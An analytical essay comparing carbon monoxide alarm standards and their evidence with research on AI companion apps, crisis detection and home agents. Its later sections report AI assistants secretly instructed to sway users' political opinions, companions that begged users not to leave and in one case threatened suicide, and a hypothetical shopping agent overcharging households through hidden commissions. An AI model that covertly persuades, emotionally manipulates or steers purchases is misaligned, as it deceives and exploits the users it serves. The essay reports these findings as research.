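At 70 ppm of carbon monoxide, the ratio of carboxyhaemoglobin to oxyhaemoglobin is 0.12, so about 11 per cent of the haemoglobin can't carry oxygen. At 400 ppm the level would climb past 20 per cent, where the brain's compensation starts to fail, but that takes hours, and the alarm sounds within 15 minutes. This gives a sleeper plenty of time to get out if a flue is blocked or a generator is running in the garage.

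At carbon monoxide levels between 30 and 70 ppm, an alarm may sound only after 30 days of continuous exposure, according to the National Carbon Monoxide Awareness Association's *Petition to Promulgate Consumer Product Safety Standard* (2024). Below 30 ppm it may not sound at all. A digital display also must not show any reading below 30 ppm, under the clause reproduced in Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2023), so an alarm in a room at 29 ppm shows zero. Manufacturers may add an early warning signal, but only for levels above 30 ppm.

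The dirtiest of the eight unvented heaters that Traynor and colleagues tested shows what this can mean in practice. It gave off 165 micrograms of carbon monoxide per kilojoule of gas. Suppose it burned 21,000 kilojoules an hour, a plausible rate for a room heater, through a cold day in a 240-cubic-metre house with average ventilation. By C = E/(aV), the level would settle at

165 × 21,000 / (0.74 × 240) ≈ 19,500 µg/m³, or about 17 ppm

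That concentration is twice WHO's eight-hour guideline of 8.6 ppm and five times its 24-hour guideline of 3.4 ppm. The family could breathe it all winter while a working alarm beside them displayed zero.

CPSC (2006) states that carbon monoxide alarms "are not intended to protect consumers against low-level CO exposures". Like the oxygen depletion sensor in a gas heater, they are meant to prevent sudden deaths. But in a CPSC pilot survey that the petition cites, 85 per cent of users believed that an alarm sounds when carbon monoxide is present, and a display reading zero is likely to reinforce that belief.

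### How the threshold rose

Early carbon monoxide alarms were much more sensitive than later ones, sounding after eight hours at 15 ppm. This threshold proved too low in Chicago in 1994 and Los Angeles in 1995, when layers of warm air trapped car exhaust near the ground and set off alarms across both cities. People in Los Angeles made more than 3,300 calls to the authorities. UL first extended the time at 15 ppm from eight hours to 30 days. Then, after comments from the gas industry and others, it required that from October 1998 alarms stay silent for 30 days at 30 ppm and for an hour at 70 ppm (UL, 2005).

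Nuisance alarms were a reasonable worry, because people who have stood outside in the cold for nothing may take the battery out. But American carbon monoxide emissions have fallen to about a third of their mid-1990s level, so weather that traps the gas outdoors is much less likely to set off a sensitive alarm today.

The National Carbon Monoxide Awareness Association petitioned the CPSC in December 2024 for a mandatory alarm standard. Its founder says doctors misdiagnosed her low-level poisoning for over a decade. The association wants alarms to sound after 30 days at 15 ppm or one hour at 30 ppm. It also wants every alarm to have a display accurate to within 3 ppm, including at low levels. Canada's standard already permits displays that show readings below 30 ppm. In 2018 the manufacturer Kidde proposed that UL 2034 permit them too, without success. CPSC staff scheduled an online meeting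 with the association for 9 April 2026, according to CPSC's *Discussion with the NCOAA on improvements for CO alarm safety* (2026).

The petition's case for displays is stronger than its case on health. Much of its evidence of harm below 10 ppm comes from studies that compared hospital admissions or birth weights with outdoor carbon monoxide levels. Outdoor carbon monoxide comes mostly from traffic, along with soot and nitrogen dioxide, so it is hard to tell from these studies which pollutant caused the harm. An experiment on people with coronary artery disease provides more direct evidence. It found effects on the heart during exercise at doses equivalent to an hour at 35 ppm, a level at which a UL 2034 alarm would stay silent for a month.

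A lower threshold probably would not bring back the nuisance calls. In federal studies that monitored homes for a week, 20 to 30 per cent had peaks of at least 9 or 10 ppm, well below the proposed threshold of 30 ppm for an hour. Homes where people use a gas stove for heating can reach 25 to 50 ppm. Some of these would set off the new alarm, but people in those homes ought to open a window. An accurate display would let a worried householder see that the kitchen is at 17 ppm every evening, without disturbing anyone.

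### Whether the alarms on the wall work

In 2011 researchers reported testing 30 carbon monoxide detectors in use in American homes. More than half sounded too early or too late. Forty per cent failed to sound at hazardous concentrations, although they appeared to be working. On many models the test button checks only the power supply or the sounder, not the sensor.

Two other sets of tests had better results. Moloney's *Carbon Monoxide Alarm Field Study* (2004) covers about 70 alarms that UL gave to its staff in 1999 and retested at intervals for five years. Moloney concluded that all of them would have warned people in time, but his data make that hard to accept for every unit. In September 2003, one alarm did not respond to 70 or 150 ppm and took 117 minutes to respond to 400 ppm, when the limit is 15 minutes. Another, from a model that the manufacturer later recalled, had stopped responding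 to 70 ppm within four months. Most of the 45 alarms with readings in the last round behaved much as they should, but they were kept in the homes of safety laboratory employees, which may not be typical.

Brookman tested new alarms, two models from each of three manufacturers, in freezing air, very damp heat and very dry air, and with weak batteries. All six models stayed silent for 30 days at 30 ppm, as the standard requires, but only one passed every test. The type of sensor made a large difference. The four models with electrochemical sensors, in which the gas produces a small current, had six failures in total, only two of them failures to sound. The one model with a semiconductor sensor had 15 failures, and the one with a biomimetic sensor, which imitates the way blood takes up the gas, had 14. Each of these two models sounded late or not at all in eight of its failures.

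Age and use may explain much of the gap between these results and the test of 30 detectors, although a sample of 30 is too small to give a reliable national failure rate. Alarms from that period needed replacing after five to seven years, and people may not notice that an alarm has expired until they need it.

### Whether alarm laws save lives

New York City has required building owners to install carbon monoxide alarms since November 2004. Wheeler-Martin, Soghoian and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of mandatory carbon monoxide alarms*, compared deaths, hospital stays, calls to the poison centre and fire department investigations before and after the law, from 2000 to 2010. Investigations that found more than 9 ppm indoors increased nearly sevenfold. Hospital stays and deaths from accidental poisoning fell, but not by enough to rule out chance. Adjusted for outdoor temperature, hospital stays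 were about a quarter lower, with a margin of error from a drop of about half to a slight increase.

The sevenfold rise shows that the alarms found gas that people would otherwise have missed, but not how many of those people would have been poisoned. A faulty boiler may run for years without putting anyone in hospital. There were probably too few deaths to settle the question. The city had about 30 from 2000 to 2005, according to *Carbon Monoxide Incidents*, a page of New York health data. If the law had cut deaths by a third, there would have been about 20 over the next six years, and a drop that large would happen by chance roughly one time in six.

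Neil Hampson, a Seattle physician, tried the comparison on a national scale. He found that deaths from carbon monoxide fell from 1,967 in 1999 to 1,319 in 2014 (HealthDay, 2016). They fell just as fast in the 31 states that did not require home alarms by 2010 as in the 19 that did (P = 0.982). This is the most discouraging result for supporters of alarm laws, but it is a weak test of them. According to HealthDay, the comparison combined accidental deaths, which fell by 13 per cent, with intentional ones, which fell by 47 per cent. On those percentages, about five sixths of the national fall was in suicides, which a home alarm does little to prevent. Hampson's later paper describes the comparison as one of accidental deaths, which would answer this objection. The test would still be weak, because many of the laws were new and covered only some homes.

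In *Compliance with Washington State's requirement for residential carbon monoxide alarms*, Hampson and Holm (2017) surveyed 354 employees of a Seattle medical centre in 2016, three years after the state's law took full effect. They matched these employees with 354 people who had answered the same survey in 2008.

| Group | Had an alarm in 2008 | Had an alarm in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 37% | 78% |
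| Renters | 12% | 80% |
| Homeowners | 46% | 78% |
| Homeowners who moved in before 2013 | – | 73% |
| Homeowners who moved in from 2013 | – | 96% |

Washington enforces its alarm rule on older owner-occupied houses only when they are sold, and nearly all buyers had complied. Of the owners without an alarm, 43 per cent said they had not got around to installing one, while 15 of the 19 renters without one said their landlord had not provided it. About a third of the homes with alarms had too few. Hospital staff who volunteer for a safety survey are probably more careful than most people, so compliance in the general population may be lower.

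The survey may also help explain Hampson's national result. Alarm use rose steeply even among owners the law did not yet cover. If the same thing happened in states with no law, then states with and without laws would have differed less in alarm use than in legislation. UL Standards & Engagement found that 36 per cent of American adults still had no means of detecting carbon monoxide at home, and nearly three in ten thought that a smoke alarm made a separate carbon monoxide alarm unnecessary.

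Figures from Maine make alarms look far more effective. Maine CDC, the state's public health agency, follows up almost every poisoning case and finds that more than 90 per cent involved no detector. The share of Maine homes with a detector rose from 35 per cent in 2004 to 65 per cent in 2013. Even using the 35 per cent figure, households with a detector would have about a fifth of the risk of those without. Detectors surely explain some of that difference. But people who buy them may also be more likely to have their boilers serviced, and some poisonings happen in boats, garages and workplaces. The agency left open whether the increase in detectors had reduced poisonings.

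Alarms seem to help most when someone else follows up on the warning. In London, the housing body Hackney Homes began fitting carbon monoxide alarms in its 22,831 homes in 2010 and sent a gas engineer whenever one sounded. McCann, Close and colleagues (2013), in *Indoor Carbon Monoxide*, counted 106 incidents over six winter months, or about one for every 215 homes. Engineers investigated 104 of them and traced 36 to defective gas appliances, which were then repaired.

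### What would settle the question

Carbon monoxide alarms would pay for themselves even if they prevented only about a tenth of the harm from accidental poisoning at home. *Cost effectiveness of residential carbon monoxide alarms* (2017) estimates that alarms for all American homes would cost $348 million a year. It estimates the harm at $3.47 billion a year, counting medical care, lost earnings, suffering and lives.

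The harm figure is the less certain of the two. UL Standards & Engagement cites a conservative estimate of $1.3 billion a year, of which alarms would have to prevent 27 per cent. A preliminary estimate in 2008 dollars was about $680 million, of which they would have to prevent about half. Most of the difference comes from how many deaths each analyst counts and the value they put on a life. At the $11.2 million per death that Krop and colleagues use for radon, and ignoring injuries, alarms would have to prevent about 31 deaths a year. At least 430 Americans die of accidental carbon monoxide poisoning each year, though not all of them at home. Alarm laws probably prevent at least 31 of these deaths a year, but the evidence so far does not prove it.

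A randomised trial would be the cleanest test, but it would have to be very large. About 50,000 Americans a year seek emergency care after accidental carbon monoxide exposure. If half of those cases happen at home, about 1 in 5,000 households has one each year. To detect a 30 per cent reduction reliably, researchers would need roughly 770,000 households in each group for a year, or 260,000 for three years. A large landlord or a utility that was fitting alarms anyway could run something close to such a trial by choosing at random which buildings got them first.

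A cheaper approach starts from the poisonings. After each one, investigators would take the alarm from the house, if there was one, and test it with carbon monoxide in a laboratory. They would do the same in a similar house with the same kind of boiler where nobody had fallen ill. A few hundred pairs would show how much working and expired alarms each lower the risk, which the studies of alarm laws cannot separate. The study would still leave out the family at 17 ppm, because no alarm had sounded in their house.

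### Crisis detection in chatbots

A chatbot's crisis protocol, which New York and California require companion apps to have, is household AI's closest equivalent to a carbon monoxide alarm. Detection usually starts with software that scores each message or the recent conversation for signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. Simple versions look for particular words, while more capable ones use a language model trained on labelled examples and can catch a veiled remark about not being around next month. When the score passes a threshold, the operator's system shows a helpline number, hands the conversation to a more cautious model or alerts a human reviewer. Developers also train the chatbot to respond carefully, so a user may get a helpline number even if the detector misses the message.

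The threshold for flagging messages involves the same trade-off as UL 2034. If it is too low, people who mention a sad film get a helpline number, and if it is too high, someone in danger gets none. Carbon monoxide alarms must pass published tests with set concentrations and times, but neither state's 2025 law specifies how many dangerous messages a detector must catch or how many harmless ones it may flag.

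Independent tests in 2025 found that chatbots handled the highest-risk and lowest-risk questions about suicide better than those in between. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, had 13 clinicians grade 30 questions by how risky it would be to answer them, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the three directly answered the highest-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk ones. The chatbots did not reliably distinguish between the levels of risk in the middle. Gemini often declined even harmless questions, the equivalent of a false alarm.

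Smaller products did worse. In *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025) sent 29 chatbots messages from a simulated user at steadily rising risk of suicide. None met the full criteria for an adequate response. Fifteen met a looser standard, and the other 14 often failed it because they did not give correct emergency contacts. Companies have since replaced most of these models.

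Both experiments used questions or short scripts that researchers had written to sound risky. Like testing a carbon monoxide alarm in a chamber at 400 ppm, this is necessary, but it leaves out users whose messages are all ordinary. A man might talk to an AI companion for twenty minutes a day in January and four hours a day in June, stop going to choir practice, and never mention harming himself. No single message would trigger a crisis detector, because the change is in the pattern across six months. The same is true of someone whose opinions or spending shift a little with each conversation.

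The counts of crisis referrals that California will collect from 2027 will also leave out any user whom nobody flagged.

### A detector for dependence

An operator could also try to build a detector for slow harm, using hours of use, time of day and what people say about their friends, but the detector would run into an arithmetic problem. The numbers below illustrate it and do not come from any real product.

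Suppose an app has 100,000 users and 1 per cent of them, or 1,000 people, are harmfully dependent on it. The detector has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, meaning that it flags 80 per cent of the dependent users. Its specificity is 95 per cent, meaning that it correctly passes over 95 per cent of everyone else. It then flags

- 0.80 × 1,000 = 800 dependent users, and misses 200;
- 0.05 × 99,000 = 4,950 users who are not dependent.

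Only 800 of the 5,750 flags, about 14 per cent, are correct. The detector is fairly accurate, but people without the problem outnumber those with it by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

| Assumptions | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% dependent, specificity 95% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 1% dependent, specificity 99% | 800 | 990 | 45% |
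| 5% dependent, specificity 95% | 4,000 | 4,750 | 46% |
| 0.1% dependent, specificity 95% | 80 | 4,995 | 2% |

Repeating the check produces more false flags. If the detector ran every week and its mistakes fell at random each time, 93 per cent of the users who were not dependent would get at least one false flag within a year. In practice it would tend to keep flagging the same people, such as night-shift workers who chat at three in the morning, so fewer users would be affected, but some would be flagged constantly.

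When a carbon monoxide alarm sounds, a firefighter with a meter can usually find out whether the gas is present. There is no meter for dependence on an AI, so someone has to read the conversations or talk to the user. At 15 minutes per flag, one reviewer would need about 36 working weeks to check all 5,750 flags, and would spend most of that time reading the private messages of people who were not dependent.

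The harm a false flag does depends on how the operator responds to it. A line suggesting a break may briefly irritate the user. Asking whether he is lonely may embarrass him, or offend him if he has just lost his wife and found the app a comfort. A message to a parent could reveal something a teenager had told nobody else, perhaps about the parent. Sending police to the home of someone who was never in danger can do real harm. Users who learn of these responses will also choose their words more carefully, and those with the most to hide may be the people the detector was meant for.

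For suicide, a high rate of false flags can be worth accepting, because a missed case may mean a death and the usual response is only a helpline number. Harmful dependence seldom needs a response within the hour, so an operator has less justification for acting on a flag that is wrong six times out of seven. The operator could instead show every user their total hours for the week beside the weekly total from three months earlier. This requires no detector and nobody has to read the messages. It would help the man who has given up choir practice in roughly the same way that an accurate display would help the family with the heater.

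## What has been measured of harm from companion apps and home agents

The detector example uses an invented figure for the share of users who are harmfully dependent because no reliable one exists. Researchers have looked for harm from chatbots mainly through trials, which randomly assign people to a chatbot or to something else for a few weeks, and through surveys of existing users, repeated months later. Trials are better at showing cause and effect, but participants usually use the chatbot for only a few minutes a day. Surveys reach heavy users, but researchers can't easily separate the app's effects from what was already happening in those users' lives.

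### Trials lasting a few weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions made a significant difference, although the March 2025 version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had reported some differences between voice and text. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures.

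That last result does not show that heavy use made anyone lonely. The researchers randomised the kind of chatbot, but participants chose how long to use it. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people are lonely, and that half of them become heavy users, compared with a tenth of the others. Then 150 of the 220 heavy users are lonely, or 68 per cent, compared with 19 per cent of the light users. The chatbot has no effect on anyone in this example. The whole gap comes from reverse causation, in which loneliness leads to heavy use. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start helps, but it misses people who become lonely during the trial for another reason, such as a marriage breaking down, and then use the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether participants would have been better off without one.

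Two smaller trials did have such a group. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. The companion had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. Among Replika users, people who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano think this may be cause for concern, but their measure counted how far an answer was from neutral in either direction, so a greater impact could be positive.

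In the other trial, at the University of British Columbia (UBC), Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many feel lonely. Every day for two weeks, each student texted an unfamiliar fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Sam did no better than the journal, although it expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Li suspects that people also need a chance to give support, which a chatbot doesn't need. The researchers stress that the chatbot did not make anyone lonelier.

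Trials of this size, with about 90 or 100 people in each group, have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, enough to make a person of median loneliness lonelier than about 66 per cent of the population. Measuring everyone's loneliness at the start might lower the detectable effect to about 0.3. If a companion made its users slightly lonelier, the effect would probably go undetected with either design.

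*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) could detect much smaller effects. The researchers, from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,028 British adults for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They trained a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that makes a language model warmer and more personal when added to its internal calculations, and more formal when subtracted. They used it to create five versions of the same model, from cold to very warm. After a month, people who had talked to the warm versions had the same emotional health as people who had talked to the cold ones, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. Their social health did not differ significantly either.

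So over one month, a warmer chatbot made little meaningful difference, good or bad, to a general population. This result only compares two kinds of chatbot. Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people had just one conversation. People who discussed emotional matters for a month ended up about as well as those who did so once, but this comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

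All these trials gave people small doses. Ten minutes a day for 21 days comes to three and a half hours, and the British volunteers spent no longer than that. Someone who talks to a companion for four hours a day passes that total on the first day. Radon researchers could learn about high doses from miners, but ethics committees are unlikely to let psychologists assign volunteers to four hours a day with an AI companion. Psychologists could instead recruit people who already spend that long, pay a random half of them to stop for a month, and see whether that half feels better or worse.

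### Following users for a year

A survey taken at a single time provides little evidence about cause. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being, though their well-being may have been lower before they started using the app. Surveying the same people repeatedly helps because researchers can see which change came first.

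Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months. In each survey, between 26 and 30 per cent had used chatbots for social purposes, which included seeking company and asking for advice on life decisions. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later. People who increased their chatbot use also tended to feel more isolated four months later.

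This is the best evidence so far that companionship from a chatbot might slowly make people lonelier, but it is fairly weak. It depends on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling more disconnected. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution. They checked whether break-ups could explain the link by making people both lonelier and keener to chat. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, people felt less connected after a break-up but did not use chatbots more. A depression that develops over several months could still increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

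Zhang, Zhao and colleagues followed more committed users in *Living with AI Companions* (2026). They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after a year on average. By then 108 had stopped using the app. Those who had used it most intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it, and they confided in it more and used it more for companionship. People who were more engaged with it at follow-up spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being.

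Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, meaning that time with the companion replaces time with people. The results are consistent with that, but use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later once they adjusted for initial well-being and use at follow-up. The link depends on use, time with people and well-being at follow-up, all measured in the same survey, so the same results could arise if people lost a job and stopped seeing friends in between, then turned to the app. The effect is also small. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced time with people.

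Both studies lost many participants. Of the 2,149 adults who took part in at least one of Folk and Dunn's surveys, 979 completed all four, and Zhang and colleagues reached only 37 per cent of their original users. Dropout doesn't bias the results if people leave for unrelated reasons, but it can hide harm if the worst affected are the least likely to answer. Suppose the app had badly harmed a tenth of the 1,182 users, and that a fifth of those people answered the second survey, compared with 39 per cent of everyone else. About 24 of the 439 replies would then come from harmed users, or one in eighteen instead of one in ten. Dropout could also make the app look more harmful than it is if people whose lives had improved lost interest in surveys about chatbots.

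*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up with 114 adults a year after a five-week trial ended. During the trial, people who used an AI system for social and emotional conversations became more attached to it but, by their own account, no more dependent on it. A year later, participants who had reported stronger motives of any kind for using AI had more trouble controlling their use. What they used it for explained more of this than how often they used it, and using it to manage their feelings was the main risk sign. If that holds up, showing users their weekly hours would miss part of the problem. But the study measured problematic use only at the follow-up, so some participants may have had the problem before they were asked about their motives.

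### Relief that people can feel

The evidence that AI companions temporarily relieve loneliness is stronger than the evidence that they cause it. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) examines reviews of companion apps, many of which suggested that the apps had helped, and then reports experiments. Talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos did. In another study, people who used a companion over a week consistently felt less lonely after each session. Erik Hermann, a marketing professor outside the research team, told Schoenberger that this was the first rigorous causal evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness".

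The chatbot in the UBC trial left loneliness unchanged, which is compatible with this finding because the two studies took their measurements at different times. De Freitas and colleagues measured how people felt straight after a session, while Li and colleagues used a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and again on the fifteenth day. Students in the UBC trial also felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal. A conversation could cheer someone up every evening and still leave them just as lonely at the end of the fortnight.

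Such relief is worth having even if it does not last. It matters most to people with nobody to text, whose realistic alternative to a chatbot is an evening alone. Elizabeth Dunn, who worked on both the UBC trial and the twelve-month survey, thinks companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly, and notes that university students have plenty of chances to meet others. Trials on isolated older people would therefore be more useful than another one on students, and their results might well be more favourable to the apps.

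Trial results on addiction are also somewhat reassuring. The UBC students who texted a person were the most likely to continue after the study, ahead of those who texted the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the Replika trial ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. These trials only cover people who used a companion because a researcher asked them to, and those who seek one out may respond differently.

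### Whether users notice

The British trial shows most clearly how feelings towards a chatbot change with use. After every conversation, Kirk and colleagues asked people to rate how engaging and likeable the AI was, from 0 to 100. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. People also felt sadder each week when the conversations ended, and more so with the warm versions. They felt less understood as the weeks passed.

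Kirk and colleagues compare this to the difference between liking and wanting in addiction research, where people may keep seeking something they enjoy less and less. They classed 23 per cent of participants as liking the AI less but wanting it more. Warm versions raised that share from roughly 21 to 25 per cent, or one more person in every 23. Among people who used a warm version for emotional conversations, which is how people mostly use companion apps, the increase was one person in every 11. These are patterns in questionnaire answers and not diagnoses, since the same people showed no decline in health. But they suggest that users would have trouble noticing a problem because the early conversations are more enjoyable, the enjoyment fades slowly, and the remaining desire to talk to the AI feels like fondness.

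Companies face the same difficulty if they judge a chatbot by how people rate single conversations, because people prefer the warm version in every early comparison. People were most attracted to moderate warmth, at half the maximum strength, and the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that level.

In the same trial, half the participants had an AI that could draw on their earlier conversations. They noticed that it remembered them and came to see it as slightly more of a friend, but memory made no difference on most measures. The ban on memory that New York will apply to children's chatbots may therefore do less to prevent attachment than expected, at least if children respond as adults do.

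Users' descriptions of their own habits are another weak guide. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* reports that in an earlier survey of Character.AI users by several of the same researchers, 12 per cent gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, while 51 per cent described a chatbot as a friend, companion or partner. Among those who shared their chat logs, 93 per cent had companion-like conversations. The questions differ, and a person can use an app mainly for fun and still sometimes confide in it. But a regulator who relied on the first answer would conclude that companionship was a minority use.

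Chat logs can also reveal problems that a questionnaire does not ask about. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. It found signs of emotional overreliance, such as depending on the AI to manage feelings or letting it make important judgements, in 63 per cent of conversations, and signs of actual harm, such as withdrawal from other people, in 12 conversations (10.5 per cent). Users who donate their chats may not be typical. Many of the records were also short, with a median span of about two hours among those with usable dates, so they are better evidence of how people talk to a companion on a given day than of how dependence grows.

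De Freitas and colleagues found that people also misjudge benefits, underestimating how much a companion would ease their loneliness. Users' impressions seem unreliable in both directions, so regulators have reason to want measurements before they believe either an enthusiastic review or an alarming one.

### A test of hidden persuasion

A chatbot might also shift its users' opinions a little at a time. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose assistant and let registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks to build trust. In August 2026 they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used the ordinary assistant. A second used an assistant secretly instructed to argue against the user's own view on universal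 basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third used the ordinary assistant and, at the end of the eight weeks, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

The secret instructions moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. That is equivalent to about 1 percentage point in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, with a margin of error from 1.6 points in the opposite direction to 3.7 points in the intended direction. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

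Part of the reason is that the assistant rarely had a chance to make the argument. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the second group had heard it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the home page, and the share rose to 60 per cent by the end. When the assistant raised the subject, it typically used about 54 words, a quarter of what people read in the open conversation.

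Estimates from the weekly surveys stayed close to zero throughout, with no sign that the influence built up. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. In an analysis the researchers added afterwards, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening within a day of the final survey and 0.059 among those who had one within a week. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, but the pattern suggests that the effect of a passing remark wears off. If so, opinion would settle at a steady level, as a gas does in a ventilated house, however long the remarks went on.

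A second experiment with the same participants is more worrying. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid everyone to discuss social media with the assistant. They instructed it to present social media favourably to some participants, while it gave others a balanced account.

| How the assistant tried to influence people | Shift in opinion, standard deviations | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
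| Hidden remarks over eight weeks, when the subject arose | 0.034 | No growth from week to week |
| A slanted conversation on a subject people were asked to discuss | 0.168 | 0.101 three weeks later |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | – |

The slant moved people about five times as far as eight weeks of passing remarks did, and three fifths of the effect remained three weeks later. An assistant has far more influence when the user has brought up the subject. Politics rarely comes up; about 0.7 per cent of conversations on the platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections.

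Some people in the second group sensed that something was wrong. On average, its members rated the assistant 0.13 standard deviations higher than the ordinary group did for "trying to persuade" them, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They trusted and used it as much as before. Most evidently did not detect the instructions, though they knew they were in a study and might see persuasive messages.

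Velez and colleagues conclude that companies would struggle to persuade people both strongly and secretly. That is a fair conclusion for the single political issue and the cautious instructions they tested. But they did not train the model to persuade, which can make a model more persuasive, and a shift of 1 point could still decide a close election. Their result is also less reassuring for companion apps, because users talk about loneliness, friends and the companion itself almost every day. An operator who wanted to influence users on those subjects would seldom have to wait for them to come up.

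For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and sometimes begged for love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The study shows that companions do this but not how often, because many participants were found through online forums and posts about such relationships. It also did not compare users of companions that behave this way with users of companions that let them leave. That would be a simple experiment for an operator to run and an obvious one for a regulator to request.

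### Home agents and children

None of these studies tested a home agent. Velez and colleagues built an assistant to talk and search, not to spend money, and their reassuring result does not carry over to one that shops. Hidden persuasion failed mostly because opportunities for it were rare and a short remark changes few minds. An agent that buys groceries has an opportunity with every order, and if the household doesn't check, it can choose the products without changing anyone's mind.

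Steering in purchases should nevertheless be easier to measure than loneliness, because the outcome is a price. If a household spends $8,000 a year through its agent, and hidden commissions lead the agent to pay 2 per cent too much, the household loses $160 a year, or about $3 a week, which it is unlikely to notice. An auditor could send the agent typical household shopping requests and compare each choice with the best offer available. If the gap had a standard deviation of around 10 percentage points, about 200 requests would be enough to detect an average overcharge of 2 per cent reliably. The auditor would not need to recruit volunteers or wait a year, as the psychologists did.

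Kirk and colleagues also measured how comfortable people were sharing personal information with an AI. Comfort averaged 68 on a scale from 0 to 100, well above the other signs of attachment. It was higher still among people who talked about emotional matters, and the gap grew over the month. The questionnaire could not show what companies do with the information or whether anyone is harmed by it, because users don't know either. For a device with a microphone, a tester could play recorded household conversation in a room and count how often the device sends sound to the company when nobody has addressed it.

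The most serious gap in the evidence is about children, because the strictest laws are about them. Every trial and long study described here recruited adults or university students, yet Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which roughly three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. Studies of adults can't show whether teenagers are more vulnerable, perhaps because they are still learning how to make friends, or whether they simply tire of the product sooner.

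New York's restrictions on chatbots for children take effect on 1 January 2027. Researchers could study the chatbots' effects by comparing loneliness, time with friends and hours of use among teenagers in New York and in states without such a law, before and after that date. They would need to survey both groups before the restrictions begin, and the comparison would fail if companies found it simpler to apply New York's rules to children everywhere.

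## Why jurisdictions disagree on bans

From January 2027, it will be illegal in New York, but not in many other states, for a chatbot to tell a fourteen-year-old that it cares about her. Gas rules also vary. New York City bans gas in most new buildings, while since 2021 Texas has barred its cities from adopting such bans.

Governments can disagree because they read the evidence differently, face different local conditions, hold different values about the home, or have different legal powers. Politicians mostly argue about evidence and values, but legal powers decided the American gas disputes of 2026, and the judges did not have to settle whether gas stoves make anyone ill.

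### Evidence, smog and the price of electricity

Formaldehyde foam is the clearest case of governments reading similar evidence differently, since Canada still bans it and American judges allowed it back. In disputes over gas appliances, the evidence on indoor health matters less than the public argument suggests. New York passed its laws largely to meet the state's emission targets, according to the law firm Barclay Damon's summary, *New York City and State Bans on Gas Appliances in New Buildings*. A legislator's vote on a climate measure need not depend on whether they accept the studies linking stoves to asthma.

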